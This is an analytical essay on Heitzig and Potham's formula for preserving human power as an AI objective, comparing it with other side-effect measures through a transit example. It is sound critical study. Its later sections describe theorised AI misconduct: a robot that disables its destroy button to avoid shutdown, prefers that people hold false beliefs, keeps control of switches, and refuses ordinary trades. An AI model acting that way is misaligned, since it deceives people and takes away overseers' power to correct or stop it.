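Empowerment measures how much people's actions affect the world, whether or not anyone wants those effects. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead measure how many goals people can attain. They cite Sen's capability approach as an inspiration and derive their formulas from axioms, much as economists do for freedom rankings. Their AI system has no task of its own and tries to increase the power of everyone in its model of the world, so a bystander counts as much as the person who switched it on.

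The calculation has four levels: a person's chance of achieving one goal, that person's power across all goals, everyone's power at one moment, and everyone's power in the long run.

### The chance of attaining a goal

A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. The person's capability for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = γ × E[ C(s′, g) ]

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. C is 1 if the person has already attained the goal, and 0 if everything has ended without it. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, with a discount for delay. If Bea wants to take the train tomorrow, the train runs on 80% of mornings and γ is 0.99, her capability is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79.

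To calculate this, the robot must predict how Bea would act if she had that goal and what the robot itself will do. Because of the second prediction, a routing agent gets no credit for being able to reopen the bicycle route if it isn't going to, which fixes a fault in AUP.

Six axioms restrict the formula. One requires capability to be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and another requires it to depend only on the capabilities that might follow at the next step. Together they allow any formula of the form F(E[ f(C(s′, g)) ]), where F and f are continuous, increasing functions that meet two limits. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest functions that work, which they call a pragmatic choice. They could have used f(x) = x² and F(y) = γ√y, which would score a coin toss as 0.71γ instead of 0.5γ. So the axioms don't determine how much an unreliable train lowers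 Bea's capability score.

### One person's power

A person's individual power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal the person might have, and ζ is a number greater than 1. Seven axioms lead to this formula:

1. By the first four, the score depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, rises with every capability, ignores unreachable goals, and compares two situations without regard to goals that are equally attainable in both. This implies a sum over goals of some increasing function of capability.
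2. By the fifth, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The function must then curve upwards, so two certain goals are better than four coin tosses.
3. By the sixth, delaying everything equally never reverses a comparison. This makes the function a power of C.
4. By the seventh, a person's powers in two unrelated parts of life add up, which gives the logarithm.

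Suppose each of Bea's four journeys is a goal that she can attain for certain and without delay. Her power is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Ending any one of the blue bus, the bicycle route or the train leaves her with log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and leaving only the train gives her 0 bits. These figures match those for potential empowerment, and the order is the same as under the counting rule.

The measure differs from counting when services are unreliable. With ζ at 2, a blue bus that came only every other morning would make the sum 3 + 0.5² = 3.25, leaving Bea with 1.70 bits. That is a loss of 0.30 bits, nearly three-quarters of what she would lose if the bus stopped altogether. If the city instead had one driver for both buses and sent out one of them at random each morning, Bea could always catch a bus, but her power would fall to log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits. She would score higher if the city scrapped the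 blue bus and ran the red one every day. This result is odd if she doesn't care about the colour, and it arises because the list treats each bus as a separate goal.

The axioms don't fix ζ either. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly for its symmetry. If Bea controls which of four outcomes occurs, she has +2 bits. If one of them occurs at random whatever she does, the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so she has −2 bits. Only ζ = 2 makes the two scores equal and opposite. However, Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one goal, so a person always attains at least one and can never score below zero. The argument for ζ = 2 therefore works only if that requirement is dropped, as it is in the figures for Bea and in several of their examples.

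### The best menu for someone who makes mistakes

Longer menus are not always better under this measure, because people make mistakes. Suppose a person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as to pick any particular one of the others. With k options, they pick correctly with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Each extra option adds a goal but makes every goal harder to attain. Power is highest when

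k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β at 3 and ζ at 2, e^β is about 20.1 and the best menu has 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

This is an improvement on empowerment, which would keep rising with the length of the menu. But Bea would pick the wrong option from her "best" menu nearly half the time. With ζ at 3, the best menu would have 10 options and she would pick correctly 69% of the time. The number of mistakes the robot accepts on her behalf therefore depends on the value of ζ, which Heitzig and Potham chose largely for its symmetry.

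The model also leaves out the effort of reading a menu. Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggested values of β between about 3 and 7 for people who make mistakes 0.1% to 5% of the time, in an earlier version of the work titled *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. At β = 7, the best menu has about 1,100 options, which most people would find overwhelming.

### Everyone's power at one moment

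The next formula combines individual powers:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone, and the parameter ξ > 0 sets how strongly P penalizes inequality. Under the axioms, P must rise when anyone gains power, must not depend on which person has which level of power, and must stay the same if we add a person with unlimited power. Heitzig and Potham offer two ways to account for inequality. One requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. The other requires that some losses be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset them. Either requirement leads to the same formula and leaves the value of ξ open.

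When ξ is 1 and all goals are certain, each person adds 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain. Suppose again that Carl can use only the blue bus and the train.

| Change | Bea's goals | Carl's goals | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 2 | 1/4 + 1/2 | 0.42 |
| End the blue bus | 3 | 1 | 1/3 + 1 | −0.42 |
| End the bicycle route | 3 | 2 | 1/3 + 1/2 | 0.26 |
| End the train | 3 | 1 | 1/3 + 1 | −0.42 |
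| Leave only the train | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 | −1 |

Kranich's rule ranked leaving only the train as the most equitable result. P ranks it as the worst, because P falls whenever anyone loses power and nobody gains any. The blue bus also matters much more than the bicycle, because losing the bus leaves Carl with no choice.

When people have many options, a small gain for one person can make up for another's loss of an option. With ξ still at 1, taking one of a person's 100 options is acceptable if someone else with 100 options gains two, or if someone with 200 gains five.

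A person's last choice gets more protection. Heitzig and Potham proved that reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be made up by any gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each, as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

When ξ = 1, k = 1. If Bea and Carl have two options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Carl drops to one option, his share alone is 1, so nothing the robot gives Bea can bring the total back down to 1. If two people benefit instead of one, the starting sum is 3/2. Raising both of them from two options to five while Carl drops to one makes the new sum 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which is lower, so the robot may leave Carl with only one option.

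This protection is weak in a city, where no single value of ξ both protects Carl properly and allows normal decisions. To protect one person's last choice against gains to a million others, ξ has to be about 20, and the robot then refuses many ordinary trades as well. For example, it won't take away one of a person's three options even to give unlimited options to a million people who have four.

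A robot that dislikes unequal power may also still divide resources unequally. Suppose two people share one unit of a resource, and a share of m gives a person m² bits of power. With ξ = 1, an even split gives each person 0.25 bits and makes the sum 1.68. Giving everything to one person lowers the sum to 1.5, which the robot prefers. If power grows in proportion to resources, or more slowly, the robot prefers an even split.

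### Power over time and under uncertainty

The robot's full objective is

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ) )^ρ ]

Pₜ is everyone's power t steps from now, and γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor. A positive η discourages the robot from accepting a very bad period in exchange for a very good one, and a positive ρ discourages it from taking risks with people's power.

Heitzig and Potham list three formulas for combining power over time and choose the one that gives a lower result when power is uneven across periods. One of their axioms seems to rule out the other two, because it requires that adding a final moment of unlimited power change nothing. The axioms do allow three formulas for handling uncertainty, including a risk-neutral one. Heitzig and Potham choose the risk-averse one because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty. Setting ρ to 1 also makes L much easier to compute, because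 the robot can work it out one step at a time.

Later gains in options can outweigh the loss of a person's last choice. Suppose ξ, η and ρ are 1, γᵣ is 0.9, and Bea and Carl each have two options at every step. The sum inside L is then 10. If the robot instead takes one of Carl's options for the first step, leaving him only one, and gives both people four options from then on, the sum is 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, and L rises from −3.32 to −2.58.

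The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power the action leads to, so it doesn't always take the best one. With βᵣ at 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because their measure probably leaves out some important aspects of power, and fully maximizing it could damage those aspects. But the robot sometimes takes actions it rates as terrible. In an example from 2025, it has some chance of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

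### Confirmations, promises and an off-switch

Heitzig and Potham worked out what such a robot would do in several small models. In one, a person wants either task A or task B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers it needs before it acts. With γ at 0.99, the person's capability for each task is 0.891 with one answer, 0.964 with two and 0.958 with three, so the robot asks for confirmation once. In the 2025 version it asked for confirmation twice, because the formula didn't discount the delay in the first round of questions. The prediction that the robot will ask for confirmation seems sound, but how many times it asks depends on small modelling choices.

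The robot also has a reason to make promises. Suppose it offers two buttons, one for each task. If it labels them and commits to the labels, a perfectly rational person can attain either goal and scores 1 bit. If it does task A without asking, the person scores 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person has to guess and scores log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit, which is lower than with no buttons at all.

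A person's power includes being able to switch the robot off, but it also includes the robot's help. In a model where that help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100, with γᵣ at 0.99, the robot keeps its pause button working if the person would press it in fewer than about one step in 11. It disables its destroy button unless the chance of anyone pressing it is below roughly one in a thousand per step, because destruction would end its help permanently. Heitzig and Potham describe the robot as corrigible, but disabling the destroy button is a serious exception. A robot that overestimated its usefulness would resist most strongly when people had good reason to get rid of it.

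A robot using this measure can also withhold options from people to protect them. In the 2025 paper's example, a person with 100 units of power might want a pill that causes a permanent coma. A far-sighted robot hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step. This is consistent with Dworkin's doubt that more choice is always better, but it leaves the robot to decide which choices are too dangerous.

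### When false beliefs raise the score

The robot may also have a reason to deceive people. Suppose Bea and Carl each have one goal and must decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one cooperates, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither cooperates, each has a 1/6 chance.

If they predict each other correctly, one cooperates and the other doesn't. But if each wrongly expects the other not to cooperate, both will cooperate, because each expects that to raise their own chance of success from 1/6 to 1/3. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, this raises P from −3.32 to −1.83, so the robot would prefer that both be wrong, even though the chance of success for the person who wouldn't have cooperated falls from 1 to 3/4.

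Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. They also say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That defence depends on the measure being complete, but knowing the truth counts in the measure only where it helps people attain their goals.

The robot could gain a lot of power while increasing everyone else's. In another 2025 example, it opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. It gives people the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, since handing those over would only delay opening the next box. At first it has no use for the switches it keeps, but it will flip them if the next box opens only after someone has flipped them all.

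### One locked door, five runs

The only behaviour that Heitzig and Potham have tested in a simulation is much simpler. For very small worlds, they can calculate the robot's policy exactly by working backwards from the end. For larger ones, the 2025 paper describes a learning method with two phases:

1. The robot learns how each person would act for every goal they might have. It assumes that the person expects it to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out, which gives it a reason to make promises.
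2. It keeps that model of human behaviour fixed, estimates each person's chance of attaining each goal, and learns which of its own actions raise long-term power.

The test used a small gridworld with one robot and one person. A locked door stood between the person and part of the grid, and every open square was a possible goal. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although nobody had told it which square the person wanted.

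This is a good result for a first test, but the grid contained only one person, so it couldn't test the part of the theory that protects bystanders. The predictions about menus, confirmation, promises and off-switches come from proofs in small models, while those about false beliefs, power-seeking and dangerous options rest on worked examples or informal argument. The first phase of learning is expected to settle down reliably, but this is less certain for the second. In worlds where the same situation can recur, the equations for human behaviour may have several solutions. In one two-state example, the probability that a person takes the better action could be 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72.

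Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, tested the measure of individual power on its own in 1,000 random worlds, each with 50 states. They ranked the states in each world by individual power and by empowerment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Every outcome in these worlds was a possible goal, so the two measures would probably agree less in a world with many outcomes that nobody wants.

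### Human power as a limit on other tasks

A routing agent has a job to do, so it can't simply maximize human power. Heitzig and Potham mention a version that would suit it better, in which the agent may take an action only if long-term power afterwards is expected to be at least as high as if everyone's power stayed at its present level forever. With the numbers used for Bea and Carl, the sum inside L is 7.5 at present. Closing the bicycle route for good would raise the sum to 8.33, which means less power, so the agent isn't allowed to close it.

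In an online comment, Heitzig prefers a similar design, in which the system first discards every action with more than a small chance of reducing total human power, then chooses among the rest by other standards, such as honesty and legality. Heitzig had also tried telling a bot built on a language model to increase human power but not maximize it. The bot could discuss this purpose well, but it often told people that it was trying to maximize their power, and Heitzig wasn't convinced that it acted on the purpose at all. Heitzig would rather have programmers write the part of a system that makes decisions than have the system learn it.

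A limit of this kind has a baseline problem. If the city is going to close the cycle path whatever the agent does, the agent may have no action that passes the test. The agent can also easily satisfy the limit in ways that don't help anyone. If it closes Bea's bicycle route and opens the four-hour canoe route, she again has four goals within reach, the sum returns to 7.5, and the agent may go ahead.

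### Counting every goal equally

The canoe makes up for the bicycle because of the axiom that no goal counts more than another. Heitzig and Potham adopt this axiom partly because people's goals change and an observer often can't tell from behaviour what someone wants. A robot that guessed wrongly could do a lot of damage while calculating that it was helping. Equal treatment also protects unusual goals, such as cycling in a town where nearly everyone drives.

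But as with the counting rule, the result depends on how finely someone divides the list of goals. Losing the blue bus lowers Bea's measured power by 0.42 bits if "red bus" and "blue bus" are separate goals, but has no effect if the list has only "some bus". Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot can raise its score by influencing the list, if it is able to.

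The list of goals also determines whether the measure improves on empowerment. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can let a person either flip seven useless switches over three steps or attain any of four goals. Empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and 3.7 with the goals, but individual power is higher with the goals, as long as no arrangement of the switches is on the list. Heitzig and Potham also consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. Every arrangement of the switches would then count, and the robot might offer the switches instead of the four goals.

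Dropping the axiom would change little mathematically, because the other axioms would probably still lead to a sum of powers of C, but with a weight on each goal. The weights would connect the measure to the attribute model of variety. If we treat each attribute in Bea's first set of weights as a goal, she loses 0.06 bits with the blue bus, 0.34 with the train and 0.58 with the bicycle. This fits most people's reactions better than three equal losses. Designers could also give the canoe almost no weight.

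Someone would have to choose the weights. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could start with no assumptions about people's goals and learn the weights by watching what they do. The faster it learned, the more it would resemble an ordinary assistant. But if Bea took the train every day for a year, the robot might give cycling a weight close to zero. It could then close the bicycle route with almost no effect on her measured power.

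## How the measures rank the same losses

With equal weight on every goal, Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks losing the blue bus and losing the bicycle route as equally bad for Bea. Other measures rate the two losses differently. The table compares six of these measures on the routing agent's four changes, with Bea as the only bystander. The AUP column uses goals about parking the agent's vans, and a higher figure there would mean a larger penalty. In the other columns, a lower figure means a worse result for Bea.

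| Change | Options left | Similarity classes left | Indirect utility, taste A certain | Expected best option | AUP penalty | Human power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| End the blue bus | 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1.58 |
| End the bicycle route | 3 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1.58 |
| End the train | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Leave only the train | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

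In every column, ending the blue bus is the least bad of the four changes or tied for least bad, so an agent that had to make one of them could choose it under every measure. This agreement depends on leaving out Carl, who can get to work only by blue bus or train. If human power also covers him, it ranks ending the blue bus as worse than ending the bicycle route.

The rankings differ most for the change that leaves Bea only the train. Four of the measures rank it as the worst change, but indirect utility does not fall at all, because Bea with taste A would take the train anyway.

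AUP gives every change the same score because it measures what the agent can do. With goals about Bea's services and permanent closures, AUP would rank the changes as the counting rule does. But an agent can harm bystanders by protecting the wrong person's abilities, as some of Yang and colleagues' assistants did. The comparisons below therefore apply each measure to Bea's options.

### Averaging over random goals

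Several AI measures avoid asking what Bea wants by averaging over many goals. If those goals treat every journey alike, the average depends only on how many journeys she has. (The calculations for Bea and Carl below are the author's own.)

Suppose the value of each journey is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and no connection between one journey's value and another's. The best of m journeys is worth less than x only if all m of them are, which has probability xᵐ. The average value of the best journey is therefore

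∫₀¹ (1 − xᵐ) dx = m / (m + 1)

Bea's four journeys are worth 0.8 by this measure, any three of them are worth 0.75, and the train alone is worth 0.5.

Another distribution would change the sizes of the losses but not their order. Suppose each journey has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The three averages are then 0.34, 0.27 and 0.10. Leaving Bea only the train lowers the average by a little over three times as much as removing one option does, compared with six times as much before. An agent that weighs her losses against its own task could act differently in the two cases, although the changes rank by count in both.

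Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power by an average of this kind:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are independent and between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose one of m states to stay in forever has a power of m/(m + 1), which is 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two.

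Power also depends on how long an option lasts. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it must return after every visit. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. Similarly, if Bea had only the train and a bicycle that she lent to Carl every other day, the bicycle would add about half as much to her score as one she could always use.

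Relative reachability also ranks Bea's losses by count. Suppose each journey leads to a state that she can reach in one step and in no other way. If there are N states, ending k journeys lowers her average reachability by γk/N. With γ at 0.9 and five states, one for her home and one for each journey, losing one journey lowers it by 0.18 and losing all but the train lowers it by 0.54. When outcomes are certain, the bonus for future tasks that Krakovna and colleagues later proposed creates the same incentives, and empowerment is log₂ m, which gives the same figures as human power.

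These measures differ when an agent replaces one option with another. Suppose it closes the bicycle route and opens the four-hour canoe route. Bea still has four journeys, an average best value of 0.8 and an empowerment of 2 bits. But relative reachability falls, because it compares states one at a time and ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues used a similar case, in which an agent swaps one object on a conveyor belt for another, to argue that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some side effects. This is a good reason to prefer reachability for protecting bystanders, though it would also show a loss if the agent replaced a slow bus with an excellent tram.

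### Correlated goals and unequal weights

Independent random values are a poor model of the two buses, because someone who learns that Bea would love the red bus can be fairly sure she would love the blue one too. If the buses are always worth the same, her four journeys give her only three separate chances of a good one, and the average best value is 3/4.

The next table shows the same average for four lists of goals. The last two lists use the values in Bea's original table, divided by ten.

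| Change | Independent values | Buses always worth the same | Tastes A and B equally likely | Taste A certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| End the blue bus | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| End the bicycle route | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| End the train | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Leave only the train | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

From left to right, the columns give the same rankings of the changes as the counting rule, the class count, Kreps's expected value and indirect utility. A ranking depends on the variety of the options when their values are correlated, and on their value when goals have unequal weights.

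Correlation can also represent degrees of similarity, which the class count can't. If the buses have the same value in 90% of cases and independent values in the rest, ending the blue bus is a loss of 0.005 and ending the bicycle route is a loss of 0.08, sixteen times as large. Puppe and Xu's rule can't account for similarity, which they attribute mainly to an axiom that stops non-essential options from affecting any comparison.

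The random rewards that Turner and colleagues used in the gridworld tests of AUP correspond to the first column. In SafeLife, the auxiliary reward depended on what the agent observed, so states that looked alike probably got similar rewards. The measure would then partly reflect how varied the options are, but options that look alike can still differ in ways that matter, as when only one of two blue buses has a wheelchair ramp.

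Designers can also put unequal weights on states. Suppose the train and the bicycle each have a weight of 0.4 and each bus has 0.1. Before discounting, the four changes lower Bea's weighted reachability by 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. But, as with Klemisch-Ahlert's weights, the blue bus still has a low weight when it is the last service running. Weighting goals instead avoids this mistake, because a set's value for each goal depends on the best option still available.

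A designer who is unsure of Bea's tastes could take a weighted average of the columns, giving independent random values a weight of s and taste A the rest. Bea's score is then 1 − 0.5s if only the train is left, and 0.6 + 0.15s if the train ends. Leaving only the train is the worse change when s is above about 0.62. So if the agent's best guess is taste A, the designer has to give that guess less than 40% of the weight before the agent will treat losing three journeys as worse than losing one.

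### How finely to divide the states

Counting states raises the same problem as counting options. Suppose the train has ten carriages and the state records which one Bea sits in. With independent values, her scores become:

| Change | States within reach | Average best value | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13 | 0.929 | 3.70 |
| End the blue bus | 12 | 0.923 | 3.58 |
| End the bicycle route | 12 | 0.923 | 3.58 |
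| End the train | 3 | 0.750 | 1.58 |
| Leave only the train | 10 | 0.909 | 3.32 |

Ending the train is now by far the worst change, lowering the average best value about nine times as much as leaving only the train does. If the state records only whether Bea is at work, all five rows tie.

Correlating the values also solves this problem. If all ten carriages are always worth the same to Bea, they count as a single random draw, and the averages return to 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5. For reachability, designers could split one weight among the carriages. Either way, someone has to judge that the carriages are alike.

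For large worlds, Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing only a set of representative states. The choice of states is also a choice of weights, since every state left out gets a weight of zero.

Very detailed states can also stop an agent from acting at all. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that in a chaotic world, even moving around alters the weather. If the penalty covers every such change, the agent will stay still. Designers can reduce the penalty until the agent moves, but the penalty may then be too weak to prevent serious harm.

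One remedy, which the paper takes from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is to describe the world more coarsely. For example, a system that forecasts online sales can model broad groups of customers instead of each one. This is sensible for forecasting but risky for bystanders. A state that records only the city's average journey time would not show that Bea has lost the only bus she can board. Lindner and colleagues add that advanced systems may learn their own descriptions of the world, in which case designers would not control how finely the states are divided.

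Another remedy is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single simulated outcomes. Suppose the train fails at random one morning in five, whatever the agent does. If we simulate one morning with the agent and another without it, the train will run in only one of them 32% of the time, and the agent will seem to have caused the difference. But the probability of a train is 80% in both cases, so comparing probabilities correctly shows no effect. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea.

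### How the baseline can reverse a verdict

Suppose the city plans to close both the train and the bicycle route on Monday. On Sunday, the agent closes the train and uses the savings to keep the bicycle route open. Bea now has two buses and the bicycle, with an expected best value of 7. If the baseline is Saturday's network, which was worth 9, the agent has lowered the value of her options by 2. Without the agent, she would have had only the buses, which are worth 5, so against that baseline the agent has raised the value of her options by 2.

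A measure that penalizes absolute changes, as AUP does, would not show this reversal. The average absolute change in what Bea can attain across her two tastes is 2 with either baseline, but it comes from a loss under taste A when the baseline is Saturday's network and from a gain under taste B when the baseline is inaction.

Inaction can also be a harmful default, as it was for the car on a winding road. If the routing agent already runs the network and every service stops when the agent does nothing, Bea's baseline is worth 0, and leaving her only the train counts as a gain of 5.

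Krakovna and colleagues argue in their work on future tasks that a bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. That is reasonable for a robot passing through a station, but not for the routing agent that runs the trains. Yesterday's timetable would be a better baseline for that agent. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe default can take experts a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

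They also suggest that an agent should reverse changes that were only a means to finishing its task, and leave the results of the task alone. A routing agent that closed the bicycle route to repair it should therefore reopen the route but not undo the repair. To follow this rule, the agent needs a causal model of which changes follow from completing the task, and it is unclear how to apply the rule to tasks without a definite end.

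### Counting every option equally

The best argument for equal weights, made by Heitzig and Potham, is that an agent can't reliably know what people value. Equal weights also protect privacy, since an agent can use general information about what people might want without studying Bea in particular.

But an agent that ignores value can do great harm while keeping its measured impact low. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 100 kilograms of oxygen an hour and another releases 10 kilograms of poison. If both make the product equally fast, the system does better by releasing the poison. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down if the weight is high and still chooses the poison if it is lower. Similarly, the helper that Franzmeyer and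 colleagues trained to preserve another agent's choices sometimes blocked the corridor to that agent's goal.

In an interview on AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. The host had asked what distinguishes steering a hurricane into a major city from other changes to the climate, apart from how much people care about it. The example is a strong argument against a completely value-neutral measure, but it doesn't show that designers need a full account of what everyone wants, since they can tell poison from oxygen without one.

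If all goals have equal weight, options to harm other people count too. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because their formula penalizes unequal power. But this penalty can have the opposite effect when the recipient has fewer options than the victim. Suppose Carl's possible goals include keeping cyclists off the cycle path, and the agent gives him a device that closes it. He can now reach three goals instead of two. Even if he is certain to use the device and reduce the goals Bea can reach from four to three, total human power with ξ at 1 rises from 0.42 to 0.58.

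### Weighting by what people value

Weights let an agent distinguish poison from oxygen and a bicycle from a canoe. If the weights cover what people might later want as well as what they want now, they also protect options that someone rarely uses. Lindner and colleagues conclude that current measures need some notion of value, but warn that writing it down brings back the problem these measures were meant to avoid. Designers who could state exactly what people value would hardly need a separate penalty for side effects.

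Designers may not have to write down every weight. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that infers preferences from the current state of the world, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a city has built and maintained a cycle path, some residents presumably value it, even if Bea takes the train every day.

This method would fail people who have never had much influence over their surroundings. If a station has no ramp, an agent might infer that nobody needs one. Asking people directly would help, although some may have grown used to having less.

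Weighting options by preference can also give heavy weight to harmful ones. If Carl enjoys ruining cyclists' mornings more than anything else, taking away the device he does it with counts as a heavy loss to him. To exclude that loss, designers have to judge the option itself, regardless of how much he wants it.

### Protecting a short list of options

An agent could instead protect a few important options up to a minimum level. People who disagree about the relative value of trains and bicycles may still agree that everyone should be able to reach a doctor. Designers can leave Carl's device off the list of protected options. No number of small gains to other people would justify taking away someone's last way to reach a hospital. Heitzig and Potham appeal to minimal individual rights to defend their own strong protection of a person's last choice. But they point out that a list of basic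 capabilities is difficult to compile, and that an AI system would need a deep understanding of the world to apply it.

Setting a minimum takes less information than assigning a full set of weights. In one of Puppe and Xu's examples, a person can't rank all the options but can tell whether each is at least as good as some reference point. Suppose a journey is adequate if it is worth at least 4 to Bea, and the agent must leave her two adequate journeys whichever taste she has. Under this rule, the agent may make any of the first three changes but may not leave her only the train. That result matches many people's first reaction to the example.

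The same rule would allow the agent to end both the train and the bicycle route, since the two buses are adequate under either taste. Yet the expected value of Bea's best journey would fall from 9 to 5, as it does when only the train is left. The rule could require two different kinds of journey, but designers would then have to decide which journeys count as the same kind.

A minimum can also leave the people who have least unprotected. London and Heidari's first condition applies only if a person could reach every minimum level beforehand. Taken alone, it doesn't protect someone who already has no way to reach a doctor, so an agent could also take away their bus to the shops without violating it. A separate minimum for each item on the list would prevent this. But people can use a protected option in a way that harms someone else. If Carl's only road to the doctor crosses Bea's only safe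 route to work, the list doesn't determine whose journey takes priority.

A minimum therefore works better as a limit on another measure than as a replacement for it. The agent could rule out every change that leaves someone below the minimum, then compare the rest by expected best option. If Bea were the only bystander, the agent would end the blue bus. But if Carl must also keep two adequate journeys, and his only two are the blue bus and the train, the agent can't end either, so the only change left is to end Bea's bicycle route.
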